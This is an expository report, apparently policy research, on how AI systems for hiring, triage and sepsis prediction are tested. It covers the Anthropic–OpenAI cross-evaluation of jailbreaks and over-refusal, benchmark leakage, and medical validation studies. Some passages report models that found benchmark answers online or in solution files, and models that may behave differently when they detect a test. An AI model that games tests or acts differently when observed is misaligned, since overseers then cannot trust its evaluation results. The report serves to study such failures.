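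One of OpenAI's tests shows why the last steps matter. Testers told several models to act as a maths tutor who guides students without giving away answers, then tried to persuade them to give one. OpenAI's models accept instructions through both a system message and a separate developer message. When the testers added the developer message, GPT-4.1's score rose above 0.75 out of 1. The company that builds a tutoring product on GPT-4.1, not OpenAI, decides where to put the product's instructions.

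Google DeepMind included more information in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) than in its earlier cards, hoping to help other developers build responsibly on the model. That information may help a provider plan its tests, but it does not replace running them.

### What happened when Anthropic and OpenAI swapped models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its internal tests on the other's public models. OpenAI tested how well Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed instructions, resisted jailbreaks, stated facts accurately and avoided deception. Anthropic used long simulated conversations and fictional scenarios to see whether OpenAI's models would help with misuse, flatter users or take harmful actions, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of its report.

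The two sets of tests ranked some models differently. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, its o4-mini model generally did better than the Claude models. In Anthropic's tests, o4-mini was much more likely than the Claude models to help with misuse. OpenAI disguised each of its 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, while Anthropic's simulated users held long conversations with the models, which sometimes had permissive instructions. A model could be good at detecting disguised requests and still comply when its instructions seem to allow the harm.

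A buyer trying to learn which company's models refuse too much would also have reached opposite conclusions from the two companies' tests. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions, far more than o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model in the exercise. But in Anthropic's extreme scenarios, o3 had the highest rate of inappropriate refusals, at about 4 per cent, compared with under 1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

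In OpenAI's factual tests, the choice of pass mark can also determine which model does better. On one set of short questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers, but the Claude models answered far fewer questions. A limit on wrong answers would therefore favour the Claude models, and a minimum number of right answers would favour o3. The better pass mark depends on how the model will be used. A wrong answer about a drug dose, for example, can do more harm than no answer.

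Neither company presented the exercise as a ranking. OpenAI wrote that it was "not aiming for exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because the testers had different access to the two companies' models and knew their own much better. OpenAI's staff reviewed responses from the disguised-question test and concluded that mistakes by the automated judge caused most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models. The judge often marked polite redirections as failures, and made such mistakes more often with Claude. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models for scoring, and most of its software was a poor fit for OpenAI's models, which may have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage.

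The origin of the tests also mattered. In one test, OpenAI replayed conversations that people had written to defeat particular OpenAI models. As OpenAI had expected, Claude did slightly better than o3. Attacks designed for Claude might have succeeded more often, as tailored attacks did in CAISI's agent experiment.

### Whether practice has converged

Anthropic said in 2024 that developers used different techniques to test for the same threat model, and that even when they used the same technique, they applied it differently. This made it hard to compare the safety of their systems. Anthropic asked governments to fund technical standards for red-teaming. A year later, OpenAI concluded from the exchange with Anthropic that more standardisation would make such tests easier to run.

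Firms and public bodies have begun to share tools. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a test environment that the UK institute built on Petri, software Anthropic had released for anyone to use. In September 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reported an OpenAI executive's statement that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks.

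In 2025, firms still reported widely different amounts of testing. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and none for DeepSeek's R1. Firms also choose their own methods. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it runs safety tests at its models' lowest reasoning settings, because most people use those, and capability tests at the highest. A rival that ran its safety tests at the highest setting could get different results from the same questions. In one of the 2025 jailbreak tests, for example, Claude resisted better with reasoning switched off.

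Shared pass marks are further away. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 even though it had found that the model had reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability defined in the company's own safety framework. It strengthened its protections in response to the finding. That same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared safety thresholds that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce (Mitchell, 2026, *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears*).

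System cards, the longer safety reports that developers publish with new models, give a hospital or employer little to go on:

| Developer | Coverage closest to high-risk uses | What a buyer would still need |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A health section in the GPT-5.2 card; a fairness test in the GPT-5.6 card; tests of behaviour towards teenagers in the August 2026 update | Missed emergencies in a triage tool; errors in ranking applicants; accuracy of marks |
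| Anthropic | Tests of user wellbeing, child safety and bias in the Claude Opus 5 card | The same results for the finished product, by group |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control and dangerous capabilities in the Grok 4.20 card | Any test designed for healthcare, hiring, education or policing |

The health section is in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The bias section of OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.6 is less than a page long and contains one test, of "first-person fairness". This means fair treatment of the person using the chatbot, whereas a hiring tool judges applicants who are not part of the conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also covers compliance with the company's Usage Policy. The scope set out in the introduction to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes none of the four fields.

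Even the term "high-risk" can mislead a buyer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses it for fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where knowledge can be used for good or harm.

### The case for variety

If every firm ran the same test, the results would be easier to compare, but every firm would miss the same kinds of weakness. Suppose a red team finds 60 per cent of a triage tool's weaknesses. A second team using the same methods may find the same 60 per cent. If the second team is equally skilled but its misses are unrelated to the first team's, the two together should find 84 per cent (1 − 0.4 × 0.4).

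The maths tutor test shows that testing with a narrow set of attacks can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority or sympathy, such as an urgent exam deadline, but was more likely to accept a claim that the tutoring rules had changed. OpenAI's o3 was more vulnerable to the appeals than to the claimed rule change. A test that used only one of these approaches would have made one model look much stronger than the other.

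OpenAI and Anthropic each saw value in the other's ideas. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's tests went beyond OpenAI's own priorities to cover less conventional situations, including whistleblowing. Anthropic argued, in a report quoted by VentureBeat, that no single team can explore every useful way to test a model. Feffer and colleagues likewise found that red-teaming in all six of their cases exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

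This evidence supports letting red teams choose their own attacks and bring in people with different expertise when they search for new failures. It does not support letting each firm choose the scoring rule or pass mark for results that buyers will compare. A pass mark also should not apply to the number of flaws found in this open-ended search, because firms could then improve their results by hiring less capable testers.

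A failure one team discovers can become part of a fixed test for everyone. In 2024, Anthropic described a version of this process in which experts first probe a model freely, then settle on the methods that work, and a language model generates hundreds or thousands of variations. If a red team found that a triage tool overlooked heart attacks when patients described them as indigestion, testers could write new cases with that pattern and run them on every triage tool.

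## What a test protocol must fix so that results can be compared

Even if testers turn the indigestion cases into a fixed test for triage tools, two laboratories that run it on the same tool may get different results, as the institutes in Singapore and South Korea did with their office tasks. To prevent this, laboratories need to follow the same protocol, meaning the full set of procedures for choosing test items, running the system and scoring its output.

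### What to settle before testing

A protocol has to settle seven things. The examples in the table are for the hiring tool, and the figures are invented.

| The protocol fixes | Example | If the protocol leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | The tool puts forward at least 90 per cent of qualified applicants for warehouse jobs | Laboratories measure different things under the same name |
| The system | Version 4.2, with its instructions, cut-off score and model settings | The result may describe a product that nobody uses |
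| The test items | 3,000 past applications, drawn at random from 20 employers' files | A firm can pick applications that its tool handles well |
| The number of runs | Five for each application | A lucky run can make an erratic tool look reliable |
| The scoring | Two recruiters decide who was qualified, and a third settles disagreements | Each firm decides what counts as a mistake |
| The uncertainty | A 95 per cent confidence interval for each group of applicants | A difference due to chance can look real |
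| The report | A common form covering all of the above, plus known gaps | Buyers cannot tell whether two results are comparable |

A test protocol must first fix the claim being tested, because the other choices depend on it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which AI institutes from nine countries and the EU completed in July 2026, uses hiring as an example. One employer may want a tool that misses few strong candidates, while another may want one that lets few unqualified candidates through. A tool that puts every applicant forward would satisfy only the first employer.

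The network recommends scoring every product the same way, but allows prompts and settings to vary if the aim is to find the most each model can do. A laboratory testing a finished hiring tool has less reason to vary them, since applicants will face the tool as the provider ships it. The laboratory also needs to record which company hosts the underlying model. The same model can have materially different capabilities on different hosts, for instance because one host stores its parameters less precisely, and a provider could switch hosts without changing anything in its own product.

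Testers often adjust prompts or scoring instructions as they go. According to the international network, doing this on the same items used for the final result is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, the network suggests reserving 20 to 30 per cent of the items for the final test and not looking at them beforehand.

Running each test item several times can distinguish tools that look identical after one run. Suppose two tools each judge 70 per cent of job applications correctly. One always fails on the same 30 per cent, say those with foreign certificates, so the employer can pass those to a person. The other fails on a different, unpredictable 30 per cent each time. Princeton University researchers make this argument in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), drawing on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.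 Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but a combined measure of reliability barely improved. Models released since then may be more reliable, but a buyer should not infer reliability from accuracy.

For the report, the network recommends keeping every input, output and judge's decision, together with the settings. The *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil society groups, warns that a developer may withdraw the model that serves as judge, which breaks the test. If that happens, a laboratory that has kept the old responses can score them again with a new judge and see how much the change of judge alone affects the result.

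### What a confidence interval covers

Canada's AI safety institute gives an example in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the country's industry department, ISED. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74 to 89 per cent. By the same method, a model with 87 correct answers has an interval of about 79 to 92 per cent. The intervals overlap so much that the four extra answers are weak evidence that the second model is better. If both models answered the same questions, comparing their answers question by question may measure the difference more precisely.

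*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy that an interval can describe. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, and generalised accuracy is performance on all similar questions. An employer buying the hiring tool needs to know its generalised accuracy, because the employer cares about future applications. Running each test application many times can make benchmark accuracy almost certain, but generalised accuracy would remain uncertain because a different set of applications might have been easier or harder. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

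The full report, numbered AI 800-3, analyses 22 models on three benchmarks with a generalised linear mixed model. This statistical method estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulty together. In a simple version, the chance *p* that a model of ability *a* correctly answers a question of difficulty *d* satisfies

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*.

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73 per cent chance. The method often gave narrower intervals than existing techniques, although it needs more assumptions about the questions. It also showed that some of the models answered the same question less consistently on a test of logical fallacies than on word problems about tables, although they averaged about 83 per cent on both.

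NIST AI 800-3, published in February 2026, gives laboratories a sound way to state uncertainty, but the three benchmarks it uses are general tests of language models, not tests of hiring or triage systems.

### How many tests a rare failure takes

Kaur's sample sizes follow from a general rule. For a tool that has gone through *n* independent tests without failing, the 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate *p* at which the chance of such a clean result falls to 5 per cent:

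(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

A laboratory needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to show that a tool fails in fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases. To show this separately for each of eight population groups, it needs about 24,000. If it spread 3,000 tests evenly over the groups, each would get 375, and finding no failures would show only that the failure rate in each group was below 0.8 per cent.

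Requiring no failures at all would also reject many good products. A tool that fails once in 10,000 cases is ten times better than the limit, but it has only a 74 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 tests cleanly, and a 9 per cent chance of doing so in all eight groups. With one failure in 3,000 tests, the upper bound rises to about 0.16 per cent. A larger test that tolerates a few failures is fairer to good products and slightly stricter on bad ones:

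| Tests per group | Failures allowed per group | Tool failing once in 1,000 cases passes one group | Tool failing once in 10,000 cases passes one group | The same tool passes all eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 5% | 74% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 3% | Over 99% | 97% |

The fairer test takes 80,000 items. Running each item five times, as the Princeton researchers did with their tasks, would take 400,000 runs. That may be affordable for software that reads CVs, but not if doctors have to agree on the right answer for every item. The international network leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

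These numbers also include only cases in which the failure could happen. To support a claim about missed heart attacks, a laboratory must test the system on 3,000 patients who had heart attacks, not 3,000 visitors to an emergency department. The tests must be independent. Three hundred CVs, each in ten wordings, provide less evidence than 3,000 different CVs, and running one CV ten times measures the system's consistency rather than how it treats other applicants.

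The rule also assumes that the test items represent real use. Suppose one in ten real applications is a phone photograph of a paper CV, and the hiring tool misreads 5 per cent of these. Photographs alone cause failures in 0.5 per cent of all applications, five times the limit. If the test contains only typed files, the tool could pass all 3,000 tests, or even 300,000.

### When test items leak into training data

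Language models learn from vast amounts of text, much of it from the internet, so a published benchmark may end up in the training data of later models. Those models can then score well because they have already seen the answers. Some test designers add a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that helps detect such leaks, but ISED says it is hard to keep any public information out of training data.

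The usual remedy for leakage of test items into training data is a blind test set, which testers withhold from developers. ISED argues that testers must withhold a large proportion of the items, because developers can use published ones to generate similar items for training. Testers can also publish part of the set and compare scores on the public and withheld items. If a model gets 92 per cent on the public items and 78 per cent on withheld items of equal difficulty, leakage is a likely explanation.

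Answers can also leak during a test. The international network cites cases of models that searched for benchmark answers online or found solution files in the test environment, and it recommends switching off internet access unless the task needs it.

NIST started a blind-test programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Organisations supply unpublished data and a task, developers volunteer models, and NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment. In its road map, NIST (2026) plans to publish each model's name, scores and uncertainty. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests:

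- controlling quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor devices (641 trials);
- checking variants in the human genome (10,000 trials);
- recognising public safety events in images (3,000 trials).

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, whose evaluation period was set to start in August 2026, fixes the data, measure and scoring for all participants. This makes it the closest of NIST's 2026 projects to a common test. But it launched with results from a single example model, and none of its tests covers hiring, education or triage. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests eventually, but its *FAQs* caution that for now a model's results should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks.

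Blind tests are harder for outsiders to check. Chouldechova and colleagues read supposedly harmful requests and found that many were harmless, which they could not have done if the set had been secret. Answer keys contain mistakes too. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in a customer service benchmark that made agents look overconfident when they had solved the task. After the researchers removed the faulty tasks, almost all scores for how well agents predicted their own failures improved. If a provider fails a blind test with errors like these, it cannot show that the test was wrong.

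Testers can recover some of this scrutiny. For data too dangerous to publish, ISED suggests that testers describe how they built and checked the set, and perhaps release artificial examples. The same approach would work for a secret set of job applications. Testers could also let vetted outsiders read the items, and publish items after replacing them.

A blind test set becomes less reliable with use, even if nobody publishes it, because a provider can record the items when a laboratory sends them to a model on the provider's servers. Repeated attempts are a problem even with fresh items, because they give a provider more chances to pass by luck. A tool that fails once in 1,000 cases has a 5 per cent chance of passing a 3,000-item test with no failures, but a provider that entered it 14 times would have about a 51 per cent chance of passing at least once. A protocol therefore has to limit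 the number of attempts, or at least require providers to disclose them all.

### When a model recognises a test

The network also warns that a model may behave differently when something in the input suggests that it is being tested. Some models' written reasoning mentions being tested, and the network asks testers to report this alongside the results. But a model may detect a test without mentioning it, and researchers have no settled way to measure this.

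If a system behaves differently when its inputs look artificial, testing it on more artificial cases cannot correct a misleading pre-release result. Suppose a triage tool built on a language model makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 50 real cases, but none when the notes look artificial. After 3,000 artificial cases, the 3/*n* rule would put its failure rate below 0.1 per cent, when the true rate in real cases is 2 per cent.

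Only systems that can pick up such cues carry this risk. A fixed formula that calculates a reoffending score from prior arrests gives the same score for the same inputs, whoever enters them.

For systems built on language models, testers can remove obvious signs of a test by using real past records, with their abbreviations and typing errors, instead of tidy invented cases. They can also have a hiring tool score live applications while recruiters decide without seeing the scores. This should be very hard for the system to distinguish from ordinary use, because the inputs are the same. Like any trial under real conditions, it can check a benchmark result but not replace the benchmark.

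### Guidance from NIST, the AI institutes and ISO

NIST's main guidance on protocols is AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices for choosing and running automated benchmarks for language models and agents, and for reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The international network's July document still cites the draft version. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that, according to the draft, automated benchmarks work best on structured tasks with stable, checkable answers, and less well on subjective tasks or those that involve people. Much of the work in high-risk fields, including hiring, is subjective or involves people.

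Both public commenters want the draft to go further, but in different ways. The Princeton researchers asked NIST to treat reliability as a goal in its own right, which would mean repeating runs and reporting the worst outcomes as well as the average. They point out that an agent with 90 per cent accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to act alone.

NFHA and its co-signatories were more concerned with what to measure. After testing whether language models steer homebuyers by race, NFHA concluded that even a well-run evaluation can miss the most important harms if it isn't designed to look for discrimination. The groups asked for separate results by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics, and new benchmarks in healthcare, employment, education and criminal justice. They also wanted advice on what to do when a test finds harm. Their requests are closer to what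 a shared baseline for high-risk systems needs, because a precise measure of average accuracy would not reveal that a hiring tool rejects disabled applicants.

NIST's broader draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026), describes a four-stage method for assessing any kind of AI (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). The method begins with an organisation's objectives and produces a set of tests tailored to them. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026. According to a commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights, the emphasis on objectives is a remedy for the familiar problem of organisations becoming good at proving that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk.

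Tailoring makes test results harder to compare, since two hospitals could follow AI 200-2 faithfully and build different tests for the same triage tool. NIST had earlier declined to prescribe particular methods in its outline for a proposed international standard on testing because they were changing too quickly. Tailoring suits a hospital that wants to check a product on its own patients after the product has passed a common test.

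In November 2026, NIST released a further draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, with comments open until 22 February. Uplift studies measure how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. For a triage tool, that would mean comparing nurses who use it with nurses who do not.

The international network's document is finished, but it leaves out red-teaming, agents, the design of new tests and the interpretation of results. It therefore offers no agreed way to calculate an attack success rate or decide whether a score is good enough. It also deals mainly with models. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that the institutes agreed evaluators should test whole systems but had not settled how. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the next guidance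 will focus particularly on agents.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a series on testing AI, numbered 42119. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) adapts existing software-testing standards. Testers identify a system's risks, then use them to choose tests of the data, the model and the complete system. This gives laboratories a common process and common forms of documentation, but those that assess the risks differently will run different tests. Part 3 of the series covers verification and validation, and Part 7 covers red-teaming for any type of AI.

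*Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, an ISO/IEC proposal for a standard on generative systems that take in and produce text, describes current methods as fragmented and aims to make results comparable. However, it excludes specific figures such as a minimum number of prompts. One laboratory could follow such a standard with 50 prompts and another with 5,000. If neither saw a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 6 per cent for the first and 0.06 per cent for the second.

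## Tests for healthcare systems

Medical knowledge is the easiest part of a healthcare tool to test, and language models now do well on such tests. But a tool can pass them and still be unsafe to use. It may raise so many false alarms that nurses start ignoring them, work at one hospital but fail at another, or give good advice that patients misunderstand. A common test would have to measure all of these problems.

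Tools that predict sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, show how much the choice of measure matters. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4 per cent increase in mortality, so a reliable early warning would be valuable.

### Missed cases and false alarms

Epic Systems sells patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. It released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes, the model calculates a risk score from the patient's record. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's own hospital. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert:

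| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the tool flags. Here the model flagged 843 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 33 per cent, and missed the other two-thirds. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool does not flag, which was 83 per cent. Because so few patients had sepsis, the positive predictive value, or the share of alerts that were right, was only 12 per cent. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

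Plain accuracy would have been misleading. The model was right about 80 per cent of the stays, but a program that never raised an alert would have been right about 93 per cent.

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold, the score at which the tool raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more cases and causes more false alarms. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The Michigan team found an AUC of 0.63. A hospital still needs the sensitivity and specificity at the threshold it will use, because the AUC doesn't measure how many patients the tool will miss.

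Calibration is how closely predicted risks match what happens. If a tool gives 500 patients a 20 per cent risk of sepsis, about 100 of them should develop it. If only 50 do, the tool overstates the risk by a factor of two. The AUC does not measure this error because it depends only on the order in which the scores rank patients, and halving every score would leave that order unchanged. Calibration matters most when staff act on the number itself, for example by moving everyone above 20 per cent to a closely watched ward. The Michigan team found that the Epic model was also poorly calibrated.

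The team also examined how often an alert could have changed a patient's care. The model flagged a patient who had not received antibiotics in time in only 183 stays, 7 per cent of those with sepsis. This may be the most useful number in the study for a hospital deciding whether to buy the model, and neither sensitivity nor AUC would show it.

### Why Epic's figures were better

Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to the way Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing records, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model tested against these labels scores well if it finds the cases clinicians find, at about the time they find them, and its score doesn't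 drop when it misses cases that clinicians also miss.

The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and they disregarded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Singh said that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis, and did not accuse the company of a faulty analysis. A common test would have to settle that difference in advance.

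Results at one hospital are also a poor guide to results at the next. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Performance can also change within a hospital. Michigan switched off the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the changed mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, but adds that even accurate alerts can disrupt an overstretched ward.

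### The second version, at four health systems

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which it trains further on each hospital's records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems, using scores the model produced during ordinary care. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic found in its own tests. The new version outperformed the old one on every measure at every site.

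To compare the sites fairly, Wong and colleagues found the threshold at which the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases at each one, then looked at the other measures:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
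| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A single national threshold would work badly. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, the model would detect fewer than 60 per cent of Michigan's cases. A shared baseline could instead set a fixed sensitivity, as this study did, and have each hospital use local records to find the threshold that achieves it.

The table also shows why a pass mark for false alarms has to take account of how common the condition is. The model had a higher specificity at MetroHealth than in Oregon, but a smaller share of its alerts was right. If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *r* the share of patients with the condition, then

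positive predictive value = *s* × *r* ÷ (*s* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *r*)).

Sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth, so *r* was smaller and a larger share of alarms were false. The same product could therefore pass a limit on false alarms at one hospital and fail it at another, even if it separates sick patients from healthy ones equally well at both.

Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the definition of sepsis during that time (last row of the table). These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model gave warning of about 42 per cent of the hospital's cases (0.6 × 0.7) rather than 60 per cent. The exclusion is reasonable for judging the model as Epic recommends using it, but a hospital planning its staffing needs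 the lower figure.

The results also depend on whether accuracy is measured per visit or per score. The figures above treat each visit as one case and count an alert as correct if sepsis followed at any time during the visit. But the model produced a median of 93 scores per patient at Michigan. When Wong and colleagues judged each score separately by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUC there fell from 0.82 to 0.75, and staff would have had to respond to 69 alerts to find one case. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours would substantially reduce the number of alerts but would not make the remaining ones more accurate.

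A common test would share the study's limits. The study could count only patients who eventually received antibiotics and had cultures taken, so it missed sepsis that nobody treated. It also did not measure whether using the model reduced deaths. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

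### Patient groups and the severity of errors

Wong and colleagues compared the new model's AUC across age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those associated with how common sepsis was in each group. This is reassuring, but AUCs don't show whether a single threshold misses more cases in some groups than in others. Testers need each group's sensitivity and specificity at the threshold in use to check that.

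Those figures are hard to obtain for groups with few patients. The Michigan data included 32 visits by Asian patients with sepsis. If the model had flagged 19 of them, its sensitivity would be 59 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 42 to 75 per cent. That range is too wide for one hospital to tell whether the model served Asian patients much worse than others, but several hospitals could tell if they ran the same test and combined their results. Wong and colleagues pooled results in this way without any patient data leaving the hospitals.

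Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Two triage tools that each misplace ten patients in 100 have the same accuracy, even if one moves people with sprained ankles ahead in the queue and the other makes people with heart attacks wait. A protocol could have clinicians grade every error by the harm it would probably cause, without knowing which product made it, and could set a separate limit for the most serious grade.

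Red-teaming can find serious errors that are too rare to show up in an ordinary test sample. The red team for a medical chatbot should include clinicians, because an engineer may not notice that a fluent answer recommends a dangerous dose. The team can pose as patients who play down their symptoms, mention a crucial medicine only in passing, or ask the chatbot to confirm a wrong diagnosis.

### Scoring what a language model writes

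Testers can compare the number a sepsis model produces with what happened to the patient. A language model's advice is harder to check, because two good answers to the same question may have hardly a sentence in common. Developers long avoided this problem by using multiple-choice exams, but the leading models now get nearly everything right on those. Exam questions also describe cases more neatly than patients do. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," said Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit.

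OpenAI's HealthBench scores free text with rubrics, which list what a good answer should or should not contain. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes a set of 5,000 health conversations, developed with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and assigned points to each criterion, with negative points for harmful content. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets. The answer's score is its total points divided by the maximum it could earn.

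For a user who reports chest pain, a hypothetical rubric might give 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 5 for asking when the pain began and 3 for plain language. An answer that does only the last two earns 8 out of 18, or 44 per cent. Averaging that low score with thousands of others, most of them from less urgent conversations, hides the failure. A shared baseline that used such rubrics would need some criteria that an answer must meet whatever else it contains.

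*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that the best models' average score on HealthBench doubled within a year. But performance fell by about a third when the test counted only the worst of several answers to each conversation, and the models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. These results are from 2025, and newer models may do better. Counting the worst answer still matters because a patient usually asks once and acts on the answer.

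*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) assembles many separate benchmarks and groups them by the work a model might do in a hospital, such as supporting clinical decisions, writing notes, communicating with patients and handling administration. This helps a buyer who wants a model for one job, because a model that writes good notes may still be poor at diagnosis. MedHELM ranks models by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a model scores higher. A win rate can't serve as a pass mark, because it rises when weaker models join the comparison and the best of several unsafe models would still come first.

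Both projects rely partly on language models as judges, so clinicians would have to check a sample of the judge's decisions for each product, as in automated red-teaming.

### Good models, ordinary users

Even a perfect score on written cases would not show what happens when someone uses the model. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians diagnosed cases with either a language model or their usual reference works. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) reports that access to the model did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, although the model did well on its own.

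*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger randomised study with 1,298 members of the public. Participants read one of ten medical scenarios, then had to identify conditions that could explain it and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor later. Some could consult one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

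The models performed strongly when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. But people who consulted the models chose the right course of action no more often than the control group and were worse at identifying relevant conditions. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* summarises two of the reasons Bean and colleagues found. Users and models exchanged incomplete information, and users had difficulty using the models' suggestions.

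Such losses add up quickly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 70 per cent of users give the model enough information, the model is right in 95 per cent of those cases, and 60 per cent of users who get the right answer follow it. About 40 per cent of all users then reach the right decision with the model's help (0.7 × 0.95 × 0.6). Raising the model's accuracy to 100 per cent would increase that share to 42 per cent, while getting every user to give enough information would increase it to 57 per cent.

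The participants were acting out scenarios, and people with real chest pain may describe it better or take the advice more seriously. The models are also older than those now on sale. But the study is strong evidence against approving a chatbot for public use based only on tests of the chatbot alone. A regulator would want Bean and colleagues' test repeated for each product, with the product's intended users and a control group.

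### What simulated cases can establish

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* with more impressive results. Its system, MAI-DxO, has a language model act as a panel of doctors discussing a case. The system starts with a short description of the patient, then chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order before making a diagnosis. The simulation releases each finding only when the system asks for it, so it tests how well the system gathers evidence as well as how well it interprets it.

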